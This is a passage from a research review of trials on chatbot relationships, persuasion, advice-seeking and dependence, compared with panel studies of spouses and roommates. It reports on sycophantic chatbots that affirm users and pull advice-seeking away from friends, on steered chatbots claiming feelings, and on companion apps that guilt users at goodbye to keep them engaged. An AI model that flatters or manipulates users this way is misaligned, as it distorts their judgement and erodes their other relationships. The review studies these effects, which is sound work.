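- The version of the chatbot, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.
- The subject, which was either the participant's own emotional and personal life or UK policy. Participants chose topics from a menu of 25.
- The chatbot's memory. For half of the participants, another model summarised each conversation, including personal facts and any advice the chatbot had given, and the chatbot received these notes in later sessions.

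The main results compare people who had a relationship-seeking version (λ above 0) with those who had a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0).

#### Beliefs about AI

On the last day of the month, participants answered five questions about whether AI assistants are really conscious, such as whether they have feelings or are hurt by insults. People who used relationship-seeking versions scored 4.93 percentage points higher than people who used relationship-avoiding ones. They also scored 11.01 points higher on a separate question about how conscious AI assistants seem. Most participants still thought that AI isn't conscious. Because the researchers asked these questions only at the end, they can't tell how much the relationship-seeking versions raised belief and how much the relationship-avoiding ones lowered it.

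In the single-session study, the gap in belief that AI is really conscious was 0.88 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated interactions before they generalise from one chatbot to AI as a whole. Another possible explanation is that a single conversation may have had an effect that faded before the survey. People in the single-session study answered five weeks after their only conversation, while people in the month-long trial answered on the day of their last one.

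Fading probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If about 40% of the effect remained, as in the one-month follow-up on political attitudes, a gap of 0.88 points would have started at about 2.2 points, less than half of 4.93. But 0.88 is an uncertain estimate, and the month-long trial ended on the day it measured these beliefs, so nobody knows how long the larger effect lasted.

The largest effect on how people saw AI was on a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend", where relationship-seeking versions moved people 14.48 points towards "friend". This difference appeared by the end of the first week and did not change significantly afterwards, so it doesn't seem to have required a long relationship.

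The tool-to-friend result is also weaker evidence of influence than it looks. In the preliminary study, the researchers used a tool-to-friend rating as one of six checks that the steering vector worked. Someone who says that a chatbot designed to act like a friend seems like a friend may just be describing it accurately. The result on consciousness is stronger evidence because those questions were about AI assistants in general, which the researchers had not altered.

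#### Liking, attachment and memory

The friendlier versions appealed strongly to users at first, but the appeal wore off. The table shows how ratings, on scales from 0 to 100, differed between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions.

| Rating | Average difference | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
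| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Ratings fell for all versions, and faster for the friendlier ones |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Ratings rose for all versions, and faster for the friendlier ones |

The last row shows separation distress, the study's main measure of attachment. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session. Attachment was strongest with the moderately friendly version (λ = 0.5), and the friendliest version put some people off.

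Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an activity, from wanting, the urge to continue it. A person can want to continue an activity without enjoying it, as sometimes happens in gambling. Over the month, 23.0% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. About 25% would show this pattern if wanting and liking each rose or fell at random, so the share isn't alarming in itself. The comparison between versions of the chatbot is more informative. The researchers estimate that one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The estimate was one additional person for every 11 when they compared emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking version to political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one.

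The friendlier versions made no detectable difference to participants' mental health or loneliness after a month, although they slightly improved mood right after conversations. Other trials measured emotional dependence in more depth, but these results show that people can grow more attached to a chatbot without enjoying it more. A user who seems tired of a chatbot may still be reluctant to give it up, and so keep hearing what it says.

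Memory mattered much less than friendliness. Participants rated how well the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations at 83.6 with memory and 33.0 without, so they noticed the difference. But memory had no effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot. It made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend (by 2.98 points) and AI seem more conscious (by 4.53 points). Even without memory, friendlier versions seemed 13.2 points more personalised than relationship-avoiding ones, so a warm manner can give the impression of a shared history.

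These results suggest that a chatbot's notes about its user add little to the bond, at least within a month. They are weaker evidence on whether shared history matters, because people whose chatbot had no memory still remembered their twenty conversations with it.

#### Missing results on UK policies

About 1,000 people in the month-long trial were in the group that discussed UK policies with the chatbot, which argued for each one. Participants rated their support before and after each conversation, but the paper doesn't report whether their opinions changed. The researchers have also kept the results of tasks on moral persuasion and charitable donations for a separate paper.

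The policy ratings could test relational influence more directly than any published result. If familiarity makes a chatbot more persuasive, a conversation in the fourth week should move opinions more than one in the first, and the increase should be larger for the friendlier versions. Participants might start with the topics they care about most, which would distort a simple comparison between weeks. But that shouldn't affect the comparison between versions much, because the versions were randomly assigned.

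### Four weeks of debate in Italy

The second trial, Talk2AI, covered topics that many people already had opinions about. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations with 770 Italian adults. Each participant discussed one topic with one model, once a week for four weeks. The topic was climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation, and the model was GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or a model from Mistral. Participants began by writing at least 50 words about their position, and each session lasted ten turns.

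After every session, participants rated how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also rated how human the chatbot seemed and said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a relevant charity.

These ratings changed little from week to week, typically by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Carrillo and colleagues sorted them into five bands and found that people stayed in the same band more often than if the later ratings had been shuffled. Those who moved usually went to a neighbouring band, and people who started out highly convinced of their arguments rarely became much less convinced. Yet when asked how much the conversation had changed their opinion, many participants gave ratings between 60 and 90, and those who trusted AI more tended to report more change.

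#### Why people may report a change that conviction ratings miss

Carrillo and colleagues interpret the reports of changed opinions as showing that people felt influenced, not that their beliefs changed lastingly. People can find an argument impressive and still keep their position. They may also exaggerate the change because they think the researchers expect it, or misremember what they thought before the conversation. The question also doesn't cover the direction of change, so someone whose view became stronger could give the same answer as someone who abandoned it.

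Participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so the trial has no baseline from before they talked to the chatbot. If most of the persuasion happened in that conversation, as the accumulation model with saturation predicts, the ratings would look stable from then on even if the chatbot had changed many people's minds.

The wording could also hide change. A participant who accepted the chatbot's criticism in the first week could open the second session with a revised position and truthfully report being fully convinced of their initial arguments. The wide bands could hide change too. One runs from 60 to 90, so someone whose conviction fell from 88 to 62 over the month would have stayed in it.

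Talk2AI also had no control group that answered the questions without talking to an AI, so a stable conviction rating among the chatbot's users doesn't rule out an effect in either direction. For example, if conviction in a control group had fallen by 5 points over the month, a stable rating among users would suggest that the conversations had strengthened their views.

#### A critic without a side

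According to *Talk2AI*, the dataset's paper, the software added a hidden request to each participant's first message, asking the model to point out fallacies in their arguments. Later requests told the model to keep its replies to about 100 words and not to let the user change the subject. Nobody told the models to persuade participants of anything. The screen also offered participants ready-made challenges to the model, such as asking whether it was sure.

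These instructions made the model a critic without giving it a position to defend. If it had persuaded a climate activist and a climate sceptic that their arguments were weak, the two might have moved in opposite directions. On maths anxiety, there are no obvious opposing sides. The trial therefore can't show how much a developer could use a chatbot to steer people over a month.

The 770 participants were also a selected group, because 2,644 people had registered and the rest dropped out, had incomplete sessions or failed checks on answer quality. People who found the conversations irritating may have been more likely to leave, and they may have reacted differently to the chatbot's arguments.

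### Other trials with repeated or familiar chatbots

Unlike Talk2AI, *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a trial of AI avatars that encourage sustainable shopping, had a control group. Five groups each returned to the same type of conversational agent, while the sixth, the control group, had no conversation. Participants chose between pairs of products before and after each session but didn't buy anything. A software fault lost many records from the middle session, held in August 2026, so the main comparisons over time use the first and last sessions.

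In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants discussed news items with an AI in three sessions over four weeks. The AI asked why they thought each item was real or fake, then presented evidence. The conversations reduced belief in misinformation but didn't give people a lasting ability to recognise it themselves. Someone could therefore rely on an AI's judgement of news stories for a month without getting better at judging them alone.

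An experiment with an icebreaker comes closer to varying familiarity alone, although it lasted only one session. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants joined a conversation about eating habits in which a second AI agent either accepted the persuader's arguments or didn't. When the agent accepted them, participants who had done an icebreaker first changed their attitudes by 0.425 points more than those who hadn't. When it didn't, the icebreaker had no significant effect, and participants who had done one changed less than people in a version without the second agent. A little rapport may therefore make people more likely to follow an agent's example, whether or not the agent accepts the arguments, which is a different effect from making the persuader's own arguments more convincing.

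None of these trials compares a chatbot that people have used for weeks with an unfamiliar one that makes the same arguments, so they cannot separate the influence of the relationship from the effects of repetition.

### Why beliefs about AI shifted but convictions didn't

One possible explanation is the difference in topic. Many people have thought about climate change for years, but few have a settled view on whether a chatbot can feel pain. Under the model of anchored influence, people with a weak anchor should change their views more. Conversations with a chatbot also provide some evidence about chatbots, though poor evidence about consciousness, whereas a chatbot's manner is no evidence about the climate.

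But AI can change established opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a single conversation moved attitudes to UK policies by 12.9 points. So the difference in topics can't explain Talk2AI's result by itself, unless opinions on climate and health are much firmer than opinions on those policies.

The models' instructions probably matter too. The AI that produced the 12.9-point effect was instructed to argue for one side, and Talk2AI's models were not. Kirk and colleagues didn't instruct their chatbot to convince anyone that AI is conscious either, but the steering vector made the friendlier versions express emotions and claim to have had experiences, both of which suggested to users that the chatbot was conscious. A chatbot may persuade people without being instructed to if its design leads it to imply the same thing in every conversation.

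That explanation has a weakness, because a critic who points out fallacies should make people on both sides less convinced, and Talk2AI's ratings measured how strongly people held a view rather than which side they took. In the earlier experiment with GPT-4, challenging people's political views lowered their confidence by about 4 points. A similar fall could easily have gone unnoticed in Talk2AI, where ratings typically changed by 10 points from one week to the next and the first rating came too late to serve as a baseline.

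Differences in measurement may therefore explain much of the contrast between the trials. Kirk and colleagues could detect a 4.93-point difference because they compared about 800 people who had friendlier versions of the chatbot with about 800 who had colder ones. If they had only asked each person every week whether their view of AI had changed, they might have reported inertia too. Mitchell and colleagues make the related argument that persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect than persuasion within one.

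Neither trial shows whether changes in belief would affect important decisions. The €100 in Talk2AI was imaginary, and saying goodbye to a chatbot takes little time. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues showed that an AI's effects on attitudes are a poor predictor of its effects on behaviour.

A better trial could start with a month of ordinary conversations and then randomly assign each participant to hear a new argument from their usual chatbot or from one they have never used. Both chatbots would use the same model and make the same case. A third group would have a neutral chat. The difference between the first two groups would measure relational influence. If individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, the trial would need about 700 people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. A neutral group of the same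 size would bring the total to about 2,100, roughly the number who signed up for Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial.

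## Chatbot trials that measure reliance and advice-seeking

A chatbot can gain influence without becoming more persuasive. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to leave her job and gives equal weight to everyone she asks. A chatbot's advice counts for a tenth of the total if she also asks nine people, but half if she also asks only one friend. Its influence may grow further if she asks it first, because its description of the problem can shape what she tells the friend. The people she no longer asks may include some who would have disagreed with her, so a sycophantic chatbot's agreement is more likely to go unchallenged.

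Several trials have measured whom people want to consult, whether they follow a chatbot's advice and how much they come to depend on it. These trials measured few beliefs on other subjects, so they mainly provide evidence on whether people give chatbots more opportunities to influence them.

### Choosing between a chatbot and a friend

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with a total of 3,075 people. In the longest, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, a neutral version that offered several perspectives, a version that challenged them, or no AI. Over three weeks, people in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations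 in which participants might be making a mistake, so that uncritical support could harm them.

Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. The gap between these ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask the people closest to them. But the difference between the two groups was small compared with the differences between individuals. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person with the sycophantic chatbot would have the smaller gap only about 55% of the time.

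The group without AI didn't answer the weekly questions, and the question before the trial was about chatbots in general, so it's unclear whether the sycophantic version attracted people to AI advice or the neutral version put them off it. The difference between the versions appeared early and persisted, so most of it didn't depend on three weeks of shared history. People did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot over time, and this feeling rose faster with the sycophantic version, even though the software kept no memory of earlier conversations.

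Comfort seems to explain the appeal of sycophantic chatbots better than information does. In another of the studies, 228 people said they wanted understanding and validation more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical information about equally from both. Another 391 people discussed a problem with a chatbot and rated the sycophantic version higher than the neutral one for understanding and validation, but not for information. This appeal differs from learned trust, in which people return to an adviser because its answers have proved correct.

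A single conversation can also make people feel less need to talk to anyone else. In a study of 592 people, participants who discussed a problem with the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had talked it through enough (by 0.26 standard deviations). They also expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand (by 0.18). These were only expectations, and in the three-week trial the sycophantic chatbot didn't reduce the time people spent with others. However, people can see their friends just as often and still bring them fewer problems. Participants who used the sycophantic version were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7).

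The sycophantic chatbot distorted only some of the judgements that Ibrahim and colleagues measured. It had no detectable effect on how readily people accepted that they might be wrong, and in an additional study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more. When 500 people tried all three versions of the chatbot without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who preferred another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

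### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether personalisation brings people closer to a chatbot. They analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had no personal information about the user, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

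Participants' ratings of how close they felt to the chatbot averaged about 4.2 and rose by about 0.15 points per session, while their ratings of its competence and usefulness rose by 0.14. These increases were about the same in all three groups, so personalisation didn't explain them. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that memory didn't make a chatbot more likeable.

It is less certain that familiarity caused the increases, because there was no group without a chatbot. The daily topics also changed, from the foundations of a healthy relationship to setting personal boundaries, which could have made the later conversations feel more intimate.

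By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking acquaintances, friends or experts. Adjusted for initial ratings, comfort was 0.62 points lower for friends than for the chatbot, and 0.66 points lower for experts. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking people for advice fell among participants whose chatbot had no personal information or only memory. It didn't fall in the questionnaire group, which ended up 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts than the group without personalisation. The same comparison for friends showed a difference of 0.25 points, which was not quite significant.

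Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a file of survey answers seems more like a machine, and therefore less like a replacement for a friend, but they didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a chatbot that recalls yesterday's conversation may compete with friends more than one that only has a lot of data about the user.

Participants' views on how people should use chatbots also changed. They became more accepting of sharing intimate information with AI (by 0.74 points), being friends with a chatbot (0.47) and asking one for advice (0.17). The trial can't separate these changes in belief from the effect of answering the same questions twice. Both personalised versions left people less accepting of AI advice than the version without personal information, so personalisation didn't simply make the chatbot more influential.

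### Whether people follow the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people act on a chatbot's advice, using a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a randomly assigned control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal problems said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

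In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. People may therefore often follow a chatbot's suggestions, or tell researchers they did. Some may already have been planning to do what it suggested, so the 75.6% doesn't mean that the chatbot changed three-quarters of the decisions. But participants didn't only report following trivial suggestions. The rate was 62% among people with the most severe problems and above 60% for high-stakes advice.

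About 76% of these people followed the chatbot's advice after only one conversation, so a long relationship wasn't necessary. A relationship also has limited room to increase the share of people who follow any one piece of advice. It could have a larger effect on how many decisions people bring to the chatbot.

Giving the chatbot personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. But in the DeepMind trial, people with personalised versions were initially less receptive to advice, by 0.34 points for the memory version and 0.39 points for the questionnaire version. The memory version had no earlier conversations to draw on in the first session, so its instructions about how to personalise replies may have caused the difference. The gap for the questionnaire version had roughly halved by the fifth session.

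Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether people would accept obviously bad suggestions. After the last session, participants listed alternative uses for a household item, and the AI offered ideas, some of them impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Those who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the others. People whose chatbot had memory accepted, on average, about half a plausible idea more than those whose chatbot didn't, but the researchers did not correct this exploratory result for multiple comparisons. Everyone did the task only once, so the results can't show whether five days of use made people less careful.

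#### Did the advice help?

Following a chatbot's advice can be sensible. *When AI Gives Advice* describes two studies in which a total of 210 experts compared chatbot advice with the most popular replies on the discussion site Reddit. The experts ranked the chatbot advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. Harmful advice was rare in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, where a later review found that only 0.09% of the chatbot's replies were potentially harmful. A safety filter blocked harmful replies before participants saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one.

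However, the advice did not make people measurably happier. Discussing personal problems lowered well-being compared with discussing hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. People given personalised advice did report higher well-being than those given general advice. One 20-minute conversation may be too little to improve a career or a marriage within three weeks, so the result doesn't rule out benefits from better or more frequent advice.

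### Dependence and daily use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence (distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot) and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use that causes harm).

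The current abstract reports no significant effects of the randomly assigned conditions. The first version reported some advantages for voice, including lower emotional dependence, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. But people spent longer with the voices (5.56 minutes a day with the neutral one and 6.16 with the expressive one) than with text (4.35). Adjusting for time that the assigned condition has changed can create misleading differences, because six minutes a day is typical for expressive-voice users, while text users who spend that long may be unusually keen.

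The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and more prone to problematic use, and they socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for initial scores. The association was strongest for dependence. Because the researchers did not assign usage time, more use might have caused these problems, or people whose month was going badly might have talked to the chatbot more. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, but this result doesn't show whether trust leads to dependence or the reverse. If the people who use a chatbot most also doubt it least, its influence will be concentrated among them.

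Few participants were heavy users. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged about 28. Emotional dependence was also low after the first week, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Loneliness fell slightly in every group over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain the fall.

Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) asked 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group said they had continued, compared with 62% of the word-game group.

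Guingrich and Graziano also summarise two earlier trials with different results. Croes and Antheunis had 118 people talk to Mitsuku, a chatbot that predates large language models, seven times over three weeks. Participants liked it less over time and told it less about themselves. M. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues ran a five-week trial of newer chatbots, in which people who used one for emotional and social conversations became more attached to it but not more dependent on it. Repeated contact may therefore strengthen a bond only if the chatbot is good enough to stay interesting.

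### Loneliness and seeing a chatbot as human

Some experiments have found that AI companions reduce loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that suggest this benefit, including work by Julian De Freitas and colleagues. In one experiment by De Freitas's team, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, but watching videos did not. In another, the companion reduced loneliness repeatedly over a week.

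Guingrich and Graziano found no such benefit over three weeks. Loneliness, social health and relationships did not differ significantly between people who talked to Replika and people who played word games. Both results could be right if a conversation relieves loneliness for an hour or an evening without changing how lonely someone usually is. Kirk and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since friendlier chatbots improved mood right after conversations but made no detectable difference to loneliness after a month. Short-lived relief could still influence whom people consult, because it gives a lonely person a reason to open the app again.

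The Replika trial found no average effect, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because only 155 people finished. With groups of 78 and 77, the trial was probably too small to detect effects below about 0.45 standard deviations, which is more than twice the size of the effect on advice-seeking that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

Guingrich and Graziano think the average also hides differences that depend on anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to nonhuman things. They measured it with questions such as whether Replika could feel pain, plan actions or be conscious. People who wanted more company at the start anthropomorphised the chatbot more (a correlation of 0.40). Those who anthropomorphised it more reported a larger effect on their relationships with other people (0.52) and usually described the effect as good.

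But the researchers didn't randomly vary how human the chatbot seemed. Someone who enjoys Replika may both describe it as more human and credit it with improving their social life. Anthropomorphism also didn't predict scores on a separate scale of social health, so people's reports of an effect on their relationships may be mistaken. The general knowledge experiment by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming suggested that seeing a chatbot as human may affect beliefs less than seeing it as intelligent.

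### Relationships that people choose and keep for years

Researchers paid people in these trials to talk to a chatbot, while long-term users chose theirs and kept using it. If 22% of people continue with a companion after a trial and only some of them form a close relationship, the average effect across all participants can be small even when the effect on those few is large. For example, if a companion changed the beliefs of 5% of participants by 20 points and had no effect on the rest, the average effect in the trial would be 1 point.

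Paid participants may also keep talking to a chatbot they dislike, which would make long-term use look less appealing than it is for people who choose it. But volunteers may be unusually keen on chatbots, so the error could go in either direction.

Commercial companions may also do more to keep their users than a researcher's chatbot does. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps responded to users' goodbyes with manipulative tactics, such as making them feel guilty. These tactics increased engagement.

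A friend may not notice if a user confides in them less for three weeks, but after three years the friendship may have faded, leaving the user with fewer people to ask for advice. Whether a chatbot replaces other advisers could depend on this slow change, which a short trial can't measure.

Zhang and colleagues followed actual users of Character.AI for longer. They surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months, by which time 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still use it intensively a year later, and also used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their use in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

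People who were more engaged with the chatbot at the follow-up spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being. The associations with time in person were modest (standardised coefficients of −0.14 to −0.17). Zhang and colleagues measured all three at the same time, so the chatbot may have displaced friends, or people who had lost touch with friends may have turned to the chatbot. In either case, more engaged users had less contact with people who could offer a second opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial found no reduction in time with others, but it lasted only three weeks.

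## Panel studies of spouses, friends and roommates

Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly over years, can help show how much spouses change each other's minds. Spouses talk for decades, while even a year with an AI companion is short by comparison. They also know each other's histories and usually trust each other more than almost anyone else. If they still change each other's beliefs only modestly, trust alone is unlikely to make a chatbot very influential.

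### Why similar couples may not have influenced each other

Partners resemble each other most in politics, religion and education. *Evidence of correlations between human partners based on systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (Horwitz, Balbona and colleagues, 2023) combined 480 correlations from 199 studies of couples. A correlation of 0 means that one partner's score doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 means that it predicts the other's perfectly. The average was 0.58 for political values and 0.56 for religiosity, but 0.11 for neuroticism and 0.08 for extraversion.

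Partners may hold similar views because they chose each other for that reason, because they share a neighbourhood and an income, or because they influence each other. Suppose half of the people in a country score 30 on a 0–100 scale of conservatism and the other half score 70. The table shows what would happen if only one of these processes were at work:

- Choice: 80% of people marry someone with the same score, and nobody changes their mind afterwards.
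- Shared surroundings: people marry at random. Half of the couples then move to a conservative town, where both partners gain 20 points, and half to a liberal town, where both lose 20.
- Influence: people marry at random, and partners who disagree each move a quarter of the way towards the other, to 40 and 60.

| Process | Correlation at the wedding | Correlation years later | Average gap at the wedding | Average gap years later |
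|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.6 | 0.6 | 8 | 8 |
| Shared surroundings | 0 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Influence | 0 | 0.6 | 20 | 10 |

A single survey late in the marriages would find a high correlation between partners' views in every case. Surveying the same couples twice would distinguish the explanations, because in this example only influence brings partners' views closer. In real marriages, shared surroundings can also do this, if both partners drift towards what their neighbours think. Researchers therefore also measure changes in a couple's circumstances, and check whether one partner's views predict how the other's will change.

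*Spouses' faces are similar but do not become more similar with time* points out that break-ups can also make couples look more alike. If half of the disagreeing couples in the choice example divorced, the correlation among the remaining couples would rise from 0.6 to 0.78 without anyone changing their mind.

### Personality and values in long marriages

Studies of personality mostly suggest that spouses are alike because people choose similar partners. Caspi and Herbener (1993), in *Marital assortment and phenotypic convergence*, used data from three longitudinal studies and found that couples did not grow more alike over time. In 2010, Mikhila Humbad and colleagues studied 1,296 couples and found no apparent link between similarity and length of marriage. According to Replication Index's *Open SOEP spousal similarity in personality* (2020), the median correlation between spouses in Humbad's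 study was 0.11. Traditionalism, the trait closest to a political belief, was the exception at 0.49.

These couples had been married for an average of 19 years. MPR News' *Growing together maybe not* (2010) notes that the researchers didn't study more recently married couples and couldn't rule out convergence early in a marriage. If spouses' influence on each other builds up and then levels off, most of it would happen in those early years.

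Some similarity seems to develop after people meet. *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health* used the medical records of 187,926 first-time parents in Norway. The median correlation between partners' mental health conditions was 0.14 in records from five to ten years before the birth and 0.25 in established couples. However, this result concerns mental health rather than beliefs, and shared stress could explain part of the increase.

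Shared circumstances help explain why partners are similar in many traits. *Partner choice, confounding and trait convergence all contribute to phenotypic partner similarity* (Sjaarda and Kutalik, 2023) studied 118 traits in 51,664 British couples, using genetic differences to help separate cause from correlation. It found evidence of partner choice for 64 traits, but for 40 of these the correlation between partners was larger than the estimated causal effect. Household income accounted for about 30% of the correlations.

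### Political agreement between spouses

The strongest evidence of convergence comes from a study of Americans who were in their last year of high school in 1965. *Political Similarity and Influence between Husbands and Wives* (Jennings and Stoker, 2001) analysed surveys of these people and their spouses from 1973, 1982 and 1997. The table shows the correlations for the 150 couples who took part in all three surveys.

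| View | 1973 (married 4 years on average) | 1982 (13 years) | 1997 (28 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party identification | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Liberal or conservative ideology | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Racial policy | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Presidential vote | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Religious beliefs | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gender equality | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

Divorce cannot explain the increases, because these are the same couples throughout. Shared surroundings could explain them, and so could age. Young adults' political answers are less stable than older adults', and random variation lowers a correlation, so the correlation could rise as couples age even if their underlying views get no closer.

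To estimate influence, Jennings and Stoker predicted each partner's later view from their own earlier view and their spouse's later view. They adjusted for changes such as a new child, a higher income or more education. For party identification, the four estimates ranged from 0.21 to 0.39. A person whose spouse was 40 points away on a 0–100 scale would therefore move about 8 to 16 points toward the spouse over the 9 or 15 years between surveys. Estimates for other topics ranged from about zero to 0.87, and many were imprecise. The model didn't include the couple's neighbours or the news they followed, so some of the estimated influence may be the effect of shared surroundings.

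Spouses generally influenced each other more in the later period, when their marriages had lasted 26 years on average rather than 13. Spouses may become more important as other influences fade. But Jennings and Stoker also suggest that influence may always have been stronger in the marriages that lasted, since about a fifth of the earlier marriages they could trace to 1997 had failed by then. Studies of long-term chatbot users have the same problem, because people who found a chatbot unconvincing may have stopped using it.

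Spouses' answers became more alike, but the spouses didn't report this. Among respondents who talked about politics with their spouse, the share who said they never disagreed fell from 32% in 1973 to 23% in 1997. In Talk2AI, by contrast, people reported changes of opinion that didn't appear in their conviction ratings. Both results are reasons not to measure influence by asking people whether it happened.

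#### More recent couples

Americans now seem to choose partners who already share their politics. In Iyengar, Konitzer and Tedin's *The Home as a Political Fortress*, 81.5% of couples surveyed in 2015 agreed on party, up from 73.2% in 1965. The length of the marriage had no significant effect on how far apart partners were politically.

Iyengar and colleagues also used voter records to find couples who lived apart in 2014 but together in 2016. The couples' agreement on party was 64.7% before they shared a home and rose to only 67.7% afterwards. This small rise may understate how much partners influenced each other, because some couples were probably already dating in 2014 and people can change their views without updating their party registration. Two years is also a short time compared with the marriages in the earlier study.

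Both studies could be right about the generation they studied. In the 1973 survey, 54.3% of recently married couples agreed on party, compared with 73.9% of young couples in the 2014 records, so more of the older couples could still converge. But Iyengar and colleagues describe the convergence in the older data as an exception, and two small studies they review, of 92 and 124 couples, found no convergence.

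The New Zealand study *Intimate Partners’ Political Influence* (Fluit, Overall and colleagues, 2025) used ten annual surveys of 1,613 couples to look for influence from one year to the next. The couples had been together for about 25 years on average. The study compared each person's support for a party with that person's own usual level, which removes stable similarities between partners. When one partner's support rose above its usual level, the other's tended to rise a year later. *Long-term study shows romantic partners mutually shape political party support* (Petrova, 2025) reports that this happened for all six parties and that women and men had equal influence for five of them.

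Some of the effects were small. One estimate for the Labour Party was 0.065, meaning that a one-point rise in one partner's support on the seven-point scale predicted a rise of less than a tenth of a point in the other's. The estimates might also reflect both partners reacting to the same news, one sooner than the other. Changes in how liberal or conservative one partner felt did not predict changes in how the other felt. Spouses may therefore affect each other's current opinion of a party more than each other's basic outlook.

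### Roommates and housemates

Friends are harder to study than spouses because people can drop a friend who disagrees more easily than they can leave a marriage. University roommates are useful because the university often decides who lives together. Strother, Piston and colleagues (2020), in *College roommates have a modest but significant influence on each other's political ideology*, used roommate assignments to study influence between people who began as strangers.

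Researchers surveyed first-year students at two American universities before and near the end of the academic year. According to TheScienceBreaker's *College roommates influence each other’s political ideology*, more than 1,600 students completed both surveys, and 24% changed how they labelled their politics. Times Higher Education's *US students come round to room-mates’ political views* reports that more than three-quarters of students with a politically different roommate kept the same label. Of those who changed, more than three-quarters moved towards the roommate.

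That last figure probably exaggerates the roommate's influence. A student at the far left of the scale whose roommate has different politics can only move in the roommate's direction, so even a random change would count as moving closer. Comparing similar students who got different roommates avoids this problem, and the researchers describe the influence measured this way as modest. Strother points out in PsyPost's *College students political views shift closer to their roommates views over time* that the data are from 2009–2010 and cover only one year of university.

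Roommates can also affect what people do. Matthew Pietryka and Brad Gomez matched more than 2,000 students to official voting records and found that roommates shaped whether students voted as much as parents did (PoliSciData, *College Roommates Shape Voting as Much as Parents*). But someone can start voting without changing any political opinion, so this finding doesn't show that roommates change beliefs.

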